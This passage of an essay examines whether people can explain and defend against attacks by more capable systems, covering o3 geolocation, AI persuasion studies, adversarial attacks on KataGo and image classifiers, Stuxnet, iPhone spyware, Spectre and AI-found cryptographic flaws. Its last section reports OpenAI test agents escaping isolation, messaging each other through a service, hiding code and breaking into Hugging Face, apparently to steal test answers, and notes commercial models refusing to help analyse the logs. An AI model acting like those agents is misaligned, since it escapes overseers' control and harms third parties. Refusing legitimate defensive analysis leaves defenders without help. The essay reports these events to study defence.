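The first picture showed a flat, empty plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico. o3 named the right region, which is about 300 miles long, but its more precise guess was 110 miles off. For a picture of rocks and a home-made flag, it correctly guessed a spot in Nepal near the village of Gorak Shep. It did worse on the rest. It placed a Californian dorm room in Ohio, although it got the date about right, and it placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. For a close-up of brown river water, its first guess was the Ganges, and the right answer, the Mekong, was its fourth. Alexander then added a picture of the whole Michigan house, which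 o3 placed in Minnesota.

o3's explanations were only partly convincing. It said it had recognized the plain from the type of grass, the colour of the sky and the flatness of the land, but Alexander thought it had settled on the answer too quickly for such thin evidence. He was still somewhat reassured, because plants, rocks, sky and water are all clues that people can understand. o3 seemed to be very good at using them, rather than using something that people couldn't see at all.

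Other people's results were mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports that one reader tried ten photographs. o3 was exactly right about a resort in Costa Rica, but it mistook central Illinois for Japan, an error of 10,500 kilometres. The reader noticed that o3 did best in tourist destinations, where many people take pictures, and Alexander found this the most useful rule anyone had suggested. The rule rests on few photographs, but someone who wanted to hide their location could use it without knowing how o3 reads an image. They would worry more about a picture of a famous trail than one of an ordinary street.

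What looked like magic to most people was close to what a few human experts could already do, and those experts can't always explain their guesses either. Trevor Rainbolt, a champion of GeoGuessr, the game that inspired these tests, can sometimes locate a picture that shows almost nothing but blue sky. He said he could "never explain" how he got one such guess. On one benchmark, the best AI systems were about level with human professionals, and Google's Gemini was ahead of o3.

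A later experiment gives better evidence of whether o3's explanations were any good. Piper had written a very long set of instructions for o3. Whenever o3 made a mistake, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added its answer to the instructions. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, compared these instructions with a simple request on 200 photographs. Half of o3's guesses were within 83 kilometres of the right place with the simple request, and within 102 kilometres with Piper's instructions. The difference could be luck, but there is no sign that the instructions helped.

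If o3 had understood its mistakes, its advice should have made it more accurate. Goedecke warns that models readily make up explanations of their own reasoning and will usually agree that a change to the instructions has helped. Defenders who plan to ask an AI what an attacker did could face the same problem. The AI's explanation can sound sensible and fit every case discussed so far, and defenders may discover that it is useless only when they test it on new cases.

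OpenAI has since released models that are much better than o3 overall, but at least two of them were worse at working out where photographs were taken. On Goedecke's photographs, the typical error was 163 kilometres for GPT-5.4 and 157 for GPT-5.5.

### Changing people's minds

Attacks on human minds seem the hardest to explain, and researchers have measured how AI persuades people in ordinary conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Participants each talked with one of 19 AI models, in conversations that ranged across 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how much their views changed.

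Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which approach to use made it up to 27% more so. Making models larger or giving them personal details about the participant mattered less. The most persuasive models tended to pack the most factual claims into a conversation. The density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness overall, and 75% among models with only their developers' usual training. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

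People change their minds when someone quickly gives them more apparent facts than they can check, which is a fairly ordinary mechanism. This suggests that people can defend themselves by stopping to check a few of the claims before acting. The researchers could find the pattern because they had records of tens of thousands of conversations, but a bank with one deceived clerk and no recording could not have found it.

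The result doesn't rule out stranger methods of persuasion. More than half of the overall variation had some other source, and a correlation doesn't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people. The participants were also only giving opinions, which is different from sending someone $400,000. Still, the study found no sign of the kind of persuasion that Yudkowsky calls "magic", but the models it tested were far from superintelligent.

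### Opponents that try to be confusing

None of these systems was built to hide how it worked. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and the endgame databases list the best moves. Models like o3 were also trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which probably makes their ideas easier for people to follow.

An experiment with the chess ending of queen against rook gives a small example of a program designed to exploit human weaknesses. A database of perfect play often contains several equally good moves, and a program normally has no basis for choosing between them. A researcher studied how people play this ending and built a program that chose between those moves based on what people find difficult. People made larger errors on average against this program than against one that used the same perfect database in the standard way. An attacker with several equally good methods could similarly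 choose the one that investigators would find hardest to work out.

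## Tests of whether learning one attack protects against its whole class

In the board game Go, people understand the most successful attack on superhuman programs very well. Researchers have tried several times to teach the programs a general defence, but the programs keep losing to it. A bank or an army that knows what class an attack belongs to can usually stop the next attack of that class, but in these experiments knowing the class has not been enough.

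### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

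The attacker's first trick exploited how games end. A game stops when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used for computer Go, a player gets no credit for an area that still has enemy stones in it, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, but only against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

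When the researchers trained a new attacker against the protected program, it found a much more serious attack. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of its own stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

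Looking further ahead helps KataGo against the ring attack less than one would expect. Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and researchers call each position it examines a "visit". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of games to the attack. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

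The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. They can defend against the ring attack by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. People can also learn to carry out the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

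### Practice on known positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

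*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this practice. The original attacker's win rate had fallen to 0%, but retraining it with only 8% as much computing as the defence raised that to 92%. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one. It became less effective as KataGo searched more, with a retrained attacker beating the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

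The practice did help KataGo against variants, since these win rates are lower than the original 97%. In early 2024 Wu added positions from two newer attackers, and the win rate of one, which used rings, fell from 65% to 3%. That rate also fell faster than the original attacker's had. KataGo may have been starting to recognize the class, or it may just have been getting more of this kind of practice. Even so, one more round of retraining produced an attacker that won most of its games.

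The second of the two newer attackers wins by what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, which doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to take one stone back, but Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker has set up the position so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, using 6% of the computing that KataGo's training had used. It did much worse when KataGo searched more.

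KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information to avoid the trap. After Wu added gift positions to the practice games, the attacker won none of 200 games. He also found that older versions of KataGo misjudged the same positions. The weakness therefore predated the practice on rings, which had not removed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to train against new attacks until none were left. They trained a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender, and repeated this nine times. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

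Each defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it practised on, and the last defender could also beat all the earlier attackers. But the next attacker in the series won 59% of games against the last defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained another attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games against the last defender at 512 visits, which is already enough search for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

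Both of these attackers used rings, but the rings differed in position, size and the shape of the stones inside them. People hardly notice such differences, and Tseng and colleagues expect that someone who knew how to beat one of the attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. For the program, each round of practice worked more like an instance-level fix, and after nine rounds it still lost to the tenth variant.

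Training the fresh attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender, but most of the defender's computing had gone into learning Go in the first place. The nine rounds of defensive practice took the equivalent of 282 days on a single graphics chip, while the fresh attacker took 1,401, about five times as much. Finding the nine attackers in the series took 5,114 days, or 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Once defenders have an example of an attack, they need relatively little computing to block it, and most of the computing goes into finding attacks before somebody else does. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and they recommend looking for ways to generate one with less computing.

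### A different kind of network

The fault might also have lain in the design of KataGo's network. It is a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that it might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the first transformer to play Go at a professional level. With enough search it was about as good as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

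The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11×11 board, where distance should matter little. As training went on, it became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the attack.

The researchers now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may rarely see a ring used against it, because neither side has learned that rings are worth attacking. If so, the problem is a lack of experience, but it is odd that it persisted through so many practice games that featured rings. By contrast, the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas improved after seeing four worked examples of each.

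### Understanding a class without being able to block it

People explained how the ring attack works and named its class, but KataGo stayed vulnerable. The defence failed because that lesson didn't get into KataGo, a problem that isn't part of the three-step pessimistic argument.

A bank could make the same mistake. Its managers might understand that the danger lies in unchecked requests, but train the clerks by playing them recordings of past frauds. The clerks would learn to recognize those voices and stories, and a fraudster with a new story would still get through. The call-back rule avoids this problem.

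The rule about passing protected KataGo as the call-back rule protects the bank, by removing a step that every version of the trick needs. Wang and colleagues checked that none of the later attacker's wins came from the first trick against KataGo. A programming language that makes a whole class of memory errors impossible works similarly. Two of the three defences against the ring attack gave the program more examples, and the third changed the network that learned from them, so none was a rule of this kind.

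It is harder to write a rule against rings, because a ring is often harmless and capturing the stones inside it takes moves. Tseng and colleagues mention that some beginners hurry to capture enemy stones that can't escape anyway. This habit wastes moves and makes their play worse, but it happens to remove stones that an attacker might use later. These beginners are therefore safer against a trick they have never heard of, until they learn enough to drop the habit.

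These results are encouraging about human defenders, who grasped the class quickly and could use what they knew, but discouraging about AI defenders, including any that people might rely on to guard against a superintelligence. A program can be far better than people at a task and still miss a pattern that amateurs find obvious, and people would not discover this by watching it win ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring.

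KataGo judges nearly every position very well and has seen a great many examples of the ring attack, but it still doesn't group them properly. People might have similar blind spots, which would look as simple to a superintelligence as the ring looks to us. Unlike KataGo, though, people can ask why they lost, discuss the game with someone who sees the board differently, and write themselves a rule. The researchers did all of this for KataGo in the case of the passing trick, and the rule worked at once.

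### Practice against a frozen copy

In these experiments the attacker was the weaker player, whereas a superintelligence would be the stronger one. The attacker made up for its weakness with practice. It could play any number of games against a copy of KataGo that never learned from them, and it could run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond.

Real attackers sometimes have this advantage. Anyone can download free software or a publicly released AI model and test attacks on it privately. Attackers usually can't do this to a bank's staff, a government or a city, where failed attempts leave traces and the defenders may change something before the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting Go programs adapt in a similar way, by updating themselves while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

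Keeping the defender's system private gives only partial protection, because an attack learned on one system may work on another. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human expert transferred the attack much more successfully. He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used rings against several more programs. He had learned the class of attack, so he could look for a ring in any position a new opponent gave him. A superintelligence would presumably understand its own method this well, and would then need far less practice on each new target.

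If a superhuman program can have a flaw that its training never revealed, a superintelligence might have such flaws too, and people or weaker AIs might be able to use them against it. But people found KataGo's flaw by running a frozen copy for a very long time, and a hostile superintelligence is unlikely to allow that. It might also search for its own flaws first.

### Distorted pictures

Go is only one game, and researchers had already asked the same question about programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make such a program label a dog as a bicycle by changing the picture in ways people barely notice. The usual defence is to train the program on distorted pictures. The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2023, and today's image systems are far more capable, but these experiments directly measured how much training on one kind of distortion protects against another.

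For *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models, most of them on a single kind of distortion, and tested them on eight kinds. A score of 100 means that a model withstands a distortion as well as the best model trained on that distortion. The table shows results for models trained on the most common kind, which shifts every colour value in the picture by up to a fixed amount. The kinds these models were not trained on included artificial fog, artificial snow and warping.

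| Largest shift in practice (out of 255) | Score on the same kind | Average score on six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training helped the model a lot, even against kinds of distortion it had never seen. But beyond a certain point, harder training made it better against the familiar kind and worse against the others, so testing only on the familiar kind would have made it look safer. Training on a different kind, which limits the total change to the picture instead of the change to each value, raised its average score on unfamiliar kinds to 50.7. Training on both kinds took twice as much computing and raised the score only to 50.9.

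In a later and larger version of the study, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built 19 kinds of distortion and used eight of them for the main test. An ordinary model from 2015 labelled 76.1% of clean pictures correctly, but only 1.6% of pictures with these unfamiliar distortions. The two standard kinds of practice against attacks raised accuracy on the distorted pictures to 10.0% and 13.9%, but cut accuracy on clean pictures to about 55%.

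The best model in the study got 27.7% of the distorted pictures right and 86.1% of the clean ones. Its robustness came mostly from general training on a huge collection of pictures, not from training on attacks. Better general ability therefore gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker would still have succeeded about seven times in ten.

### Training against a broader class

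A defender can also try to describe the class more broadly. Many of these attacks make changes that people don't notice, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train a model against every such change, whatever technique produced it.

To measure how different two pictures look to people, the researchers passed both through a neural network and compared its internal activity, since pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar activity. To check this measure, they showed people about 2,800 pairs of pictures, each for a second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across the different kinds of attack, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with people's answers. During training, the researchers searched for any change that fooled the model while keeping this measure below a limit.

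They tested the new model on five kinds of attack it had not practised on, and counted a picture as safe only if the model labelled it correctly under all five. It did so for 32.5% of pictures. The best model trained on a single standard kind of attack did so for 12.3%, even though it had practised on one of the five.

On a second set of smaller pictures, one version of the broad training protected better against the four test attacks than training on those attacks did. It withstood all four on 27.8% of pictures, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on them, and took a quarter of the time to train. However, it got only 71.6% of clean pictures right, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on the attacks. Another version lost much less accuracy on clean pictures, but was only about level with that model on the attacks.

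This is the best evidence in these experiments that a program can learn a class of attacks and not just examples of it. The defence worked because the researchers had found a feature that the attacks shared and could measure it. But it was still weak within the class it was designed for. When Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the most damaging change that people would overlook, the accuracy of the model that had scored 32.5% fell to 2.4%. Their search covered the whole class and did much more damage than any of the five test attacks, which were only a small sample of it.

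Kaufmann and colleagues later tried the same training on their own distortions. It averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best standard practice. The gain may have been smaller because some of these distortions, such as wood-grain patterns, are easy to see and so fall outside the class of changes that people overlook.

### Detecting attacks of an unfamiliar kind

More recent work has had better results with a different task, detecting tampered pictures rather than labeling them correctly. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that was right 95% of the time on average when the test attacks differed from those in training. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on two kinds of attack was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time on four others. When the new attacks also targeted a different image model, its accuracy was 87% to 95%.

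These figures look much better than the earlier ones, but they measure an easier task and come from standard attacks. The original ring attacker also failed completely against the improved KataGo until somebody retrained it. A detector's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are, too. In its best result, the 2026 detector caught every attack but, judging by its scores, wrongly flagged about 5% of clean pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. A bank could handle that if checking each alarm took a quick phone call, but not if it took a week of investigation.

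Artificial tests may also be a poor measure of protection in ordinary use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested image models on 23 kinds of distortion and cautions that all were synthetic. Earlier researchers found that when models were trained from scratch, their resistance to common artificial distortions was only weakly related to how well they handled natural changes in images.

Research on language models shows a similar pattern. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a model against an attacker that kept learning helped most against the style of attack the training focused on. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences that restrict what an AI agent may base its actions on held up better than those that try to detect malicious text.

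## How well real computer attacks have been explained and their classes closed

In the experiments with Go programs and distorted pictures, the researchers knew that an attack had happened and had a copy of the attacker. Victims of real computer attacks often have neither advantage. Still, investigators have explained some very strange attacks in detail, a few within days and others only after years. Defenders have usually found it harder to stop the next attack of the same class than to explain one, although they have made great progress against memory errors, which are a large class.

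### Machines that seemed to be wearing out

Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, lost perhaps 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. A centrifuge separates uranium gas by spinning it very fast, and the type at Natanz often broke down even in normal use. This time the cause was a program called Stuxnet, which had got into the plant's control systems, probably on a USB stick. From time to time it made centrifuges spin too fast or too slowly, then let them run normally for weeks. An earlier version closed valves to build up pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying normal sensor readings to the operators.

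Stuxnet's harm was gradual and looked like ordinary misfortune, much like the harm from the radioactive source hidden in the eleventh-century house. International inspectors noticed that workers were removing an unusual number of centrifuges, but they didn't know why. In June 2010, VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found the program while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. The security company Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner then studied the code. By November, Symantec had worked out that Stuxnet looked for motors running within a narrow range of high speeds, which suggested that its targets were centrifuges.

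The explanation therefore took about five months once people had the code, but nearly a year and a half from the release of that version. The valve version took longer. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but Symantec didn't describe it until 2013. The engineers at Natanz could examine broken centrifuges the whole time without finding the cause, which supports the pessimists' claim that an attack can stay unexplained long enough to succeed. But the attackers couldn't control all the evidence, and the restarting computer revealed the attack.

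The engineers could also have noticed the sabotage without finding the code. If the plant had fitted a few centrifuges with speed sensors that had their own displays and no connection to the control system, those sensors would have shown the changes in speed, whatever appeared on the operators' screens. Like the bank's call-back rule, this check uses information that the attacker doesn't control.

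Defenders didn't quickly close the class of attacks that Stuxnet belonged to. Stuxnet spread partly through a flaw in the way Windows displayed shortcut icons. Microsoft patched it in August 2010, but in 2015 a researcher showed that attackers could get around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another. Attackers have also continued to sabotage industrial equipment by other means. They cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 a program that interfered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant caused a shutdown, which engineers blamed on a mechanical fault. Investigators found the program only after a second shutdown two months later.

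### A computer built from drawing commands

FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones, was much stranger than Stuxnet, but investigators explained most of it faster. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that tracks spyware, describe finding it on a Saudi activist's phone. The attack, which came from the Israeli company NSO Group, arrived as a message and took over the phone without the owner clicking on anything.

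Three months later, Beer and Groß (2021), two researchers at Google Project Zero, published an account of how it worked. The message contained a PDF whose name ended in ".gif", as if it were an animated picture. The phone opened it as a PDF anyway, because its software ignored the name and worked out the format from the contents. The PDF contained a picture in an old format for scanned documents. To draw the picture, the phone added up the number of pieces in it, using a counter that couldn't go above about 4 billion. The attackers pushed the total past this limit, so the counter started again from zero. The phone then set aside too little memory, and data from the picture spilled into neighboring memory.

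The attackers still needed to do calculations, which a picture can't normally do. But the format has commands that combine dots by simple logical rules, such as making a dot black only if two others are black. Enough of these commands together can carry out any calculation. The attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer that could add and compare numbers, then ran the next part of the attack on it.

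An engineer who saw this file without any explanation might well have taken it for a damaged scan. In that respect the file resembles Yudkowsky's blueprint of an air conditioner, although people designed the file. Yet Beer and Groß explained it within a few months, with a copy from Citizen Lab and help from Apple's engineers. The strange part also depended on a counting error that they call a "classic integer overflow", a kind of mistake programmers had known about for decades.

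Apple fixed the error on September 13, 2021, and then restricted the route the attack had used. Before that restriction, anyone who could send a message could make the phone open files in more than 20 picture formats, some obscure, by giving them a GIF's name. A week after the fix, a new version of the phone's software moved GIF handling into BlastDoor, an isolated part of the system with few permissions. In October, an update for phones on the older version limited the formats that the original route would accept. These changes protect against undiscovered flaws in the excluded formats, and they would have made sense even if nobody had discovered the small computer.

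### The part that investigators never saw

Two years later, NSO Group was using a similar trick by another route. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes an attack that hid a picture inside a file for Apple's Wallet, the app that holds tickets and boarding passes. The picture's name again didn't match its format. Apple had hardened the GIF route but evidently had not been as strict everywhere else a phone opens pictures from strangers.

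Apple patched the flaw on September 7, 2023, and other researchers explained the underlying error two weeks later. Beer's fuller account appeared in March 2025, 18 months after the patch. The delay is weak evidence of how hard the attack was to understand, because Beer received samples only in November 2023 and then took three months of parental leave. His first guess, that the attackers had built another small computer, was wrong. Most of their techniques turned out to be well known, though they had combined them with great precision.

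Two parts of the attack remained unexplained. The attackers knew beforehand how the phone had arranged its memory, even though the phone randomizes that arrangement to make attacks harder. Beer suspects a separate flaw involving Apple's home-automation software but calls this part "mostly a mystery". The attackers also deliberately encrypted the last stage that the investigators had, and sent the key in a separate message that the investigators never recovered. In FORCEDENTRY the attackers had left the corresponding stage readable.

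Human attackers can therefore already keep part of a mechanism secret, even from experts who have most of the attack. Beer thinks the encrypted stage probably contained a way out of BlastDoor. If so, Apple couldn't learn about that flaw from these samples, and the attackers could reuse it with a different entry route. Axelrod's point about surprise suggests attackers should want this, because they can use a valuable method without exposing it. Apple could still make the entry routes stricter, for instance by refusing files that don't follow the format's rules, as Beer recommends.

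### A side channel inside the processor

Processor designers overlooked a way for secrets to leak for more than 20 years. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched may stay in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Another program can then time its reads of different pieces of data to work out which are in the cache, and infer something secret from the pattern.

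Researchers announced two families of attack of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018. Since 1995, Intel had sold processors that made such guesses. Designers had checked that a wrong guess didn't change a program's results, but their model didn't include the traces that the guess left in the cache. Cryptographers had known since at least 1996 that the time a calculation takes can reveal secrets, so the main ideas behind the attacks were public long before anyone combined them. This is a good example of an incomplete list of channels, because people missed one in a machine they had designed themselves and studied for decades.

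Researchers explained Meltdown and Spectre before any known attack used them. Several teams found the problem independently, which suggests that ordinary experts could understand it once they looked in the right place. But Meltdown and Spectre leave no traces in ordinary logs, so nobody can be sure that an intelligence agency, for example, hadn't used them earlier.

Defenders have largely closed Meltdown. Operating systems now separate their own memory more strictly from other programs, and later processors fixed the fault in hardware. Spectre has been much harder to close. One widely used defence from 2018 rewrote programs so that the processor made fewer dangerous guesses, but in 2022 researchers showed that attackers could bypass it on some processors. A team at ETH Zurich described two more Spectre variants in 2025.

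None of the three steps in the pessimistic argument explains this failure. Defenders know the mechanism, have named the class and know which channel to harden. They could close the class by stopping processors from guessing, but that would make computers much slower, so they patch variants as they appear. Browser makers have found a partial defense that slows computers less. In 2018, Google began giving each website its own process in Chrome, so that a malicious site has fewer secrets within reach. This limits the damage from variants that nobody has found yet.

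### Closing a class of memory errors

The picture errors behind FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS belong to a much larger class, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Google (2021) attributed about 70% of Android's high-severity flaws to such errors. Most of them come from C and C++, older programming languages in which the programmer must keep track of memory. Rust, a newer language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs and stops others while it runs. In ordinary Rust, a picture decoder could still miscount the pieces of a picture, but it would stop instead of writing past the end of its memory.

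Google began writing new parts of Android in safer languages and left most of the old code as it was. The number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android's flaws for the first time. The 20% covers flaws of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70% from 2021. But the number of memory flaws also fell, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common.

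Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known memory flaw, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, a rate 5,000 times lower, though Vander Stoep claims only a factor of more than 1,000. The estimate depends on a single flaw, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find others. But even with another 45, the rate would still be about a hundred times lower.

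Rust doesn't remove the class completely. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections where programmers can switch off some checks, because an operating system sometimes has to handle memory directly. The one flaw was in a picture decoder, and a second defence would have made it harmless. Android places forbidden zones around some blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes. The crash protects the phone and leaves evidence, because it is much easier to notice than a silent change to memory.

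Apple built a related defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, into the hardware of the iPhone 17, released in September 2025. It gives each block of memory a secret tag. A program must present the matching tag to use a block, so the phone stops a program that overruns into a block with a different tag. Apple's own testers tried to rebuild earlier spyware attacks to work against the new system. They reported that they couldn't, even by substituting other flaws, because the defence blocked too many of the steps. This is a stronger test than replaying the old attacks unchanged, but the testers still started from known attacks.

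These measures worked much better than the incomplete patches that Stone examined, which attackers got around with variants of the same flaws. A language or processor that checks every use of memory removes a step that all such attacks need, as the rule about passing did for KataGo, whereas a patch for one picture decoder doesn't protect the next. Rust was also easy to adopt, at least for new code. Vander Stoep found that changes to Android in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and that Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Defenders have had no equally easy way to close Spectre.

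### Flaws found by AI

People built Stuxnet and FORCEDENTRY, so the investigators were about as clever as the attackers. AI systems now find flaws that human experts have missed, and these flaws are a better test of whether people can follow a machine's discoveries. One of the clearest cases is HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

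Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical grid HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

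People had little trouble understanding the result. Mathematicians had already proved that a symmetry of this kind would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, so they knew the class of attack but had no example of it. The attack is also easy to check because it runs on a computer from start to finish. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after the July announcement. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) calls the outcome encouraging because reviewers found the flaw before anyone depended on HAWK. Withdrawing it would have taken much longer if millions of devices had already been using it.

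The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, but this discovery was harder to check. The weakened form scrambles data seven times instead of ten, and the attack is still far too demanding to carry out. The model found the main idea within a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The Hacker News (2026) describes a separate test in which five AI models each broke between six and 12 full-strength encryption schemes, so the number of results to check could grow quickly.

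Checking that an attack works can be much faster than understanding it. Mythos Preview also broke a weakened form of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers could choose a random key and watch the attack recover it, but they were still working out why some keys were harder to recover than others. Anyone relying on that weakened form would already know enough to stop using it.

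The software flaws that AI has found also seem to fall into familiar classes. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in encryption software were mistakes in how programmers had implemented sound mathematical designs. OpenAI has described flaws that its agents discovered and used in June and July 2026, before and during a break-in at another company. In June, a program accepted a login token with an invalid signature, and in July it ran instructions hidden in data it was only supposed to load. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw, already had entries for such mistakes.

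None of these was a new class, although the agents sometimes combined ordinary tools in unexpected ways, such as using a public screenshot service to carry data out as pictures. But the sample may be biased towards familiar flaws. Today's models learned about flaws mainly from human descriptions, and automatic searches often look for a crash, a typical sign of a memory error. A flaw of an unknown kind might cause no crash and match no description, and engineers who saw a report of it might not recognize it as a flaw.

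### What 700 agents left behind

The agents in that break-in were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days later. By then the company had used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands, so its staff ran a freely available model on their own computers.

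Hugging Face had also closed the two weaknesses in its data-processing system that had let the agents in. At that point it could tell that the attacker was an AI system, but not which model was involved or who was running it. It still understood the attack well enough to secure the route the agents had used. The company's system had too readily run code and followed instructions that came with other people's data. Neither weakness was the kind of memory error that Rust prevents.

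OpenAI had already tried a narrower fix, which failed. In early July its staff discovered that agents had taken control of a service that supplied them with software packages. The staff blocked the flaw the agents had used, limited what agents could ask the service to do, and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same service. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from the test environment. The response was also slow because staff didn't see how serious the early signs were. In late June they had noticed that agents were using the service to leave each other messages, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

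The agents' motive took longer to work out. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed timeline from the company, covering about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside computer that the agents were using as a base and had deciphered most of the code they had tried to hide. It believed they wanted to steal the answers to their test.

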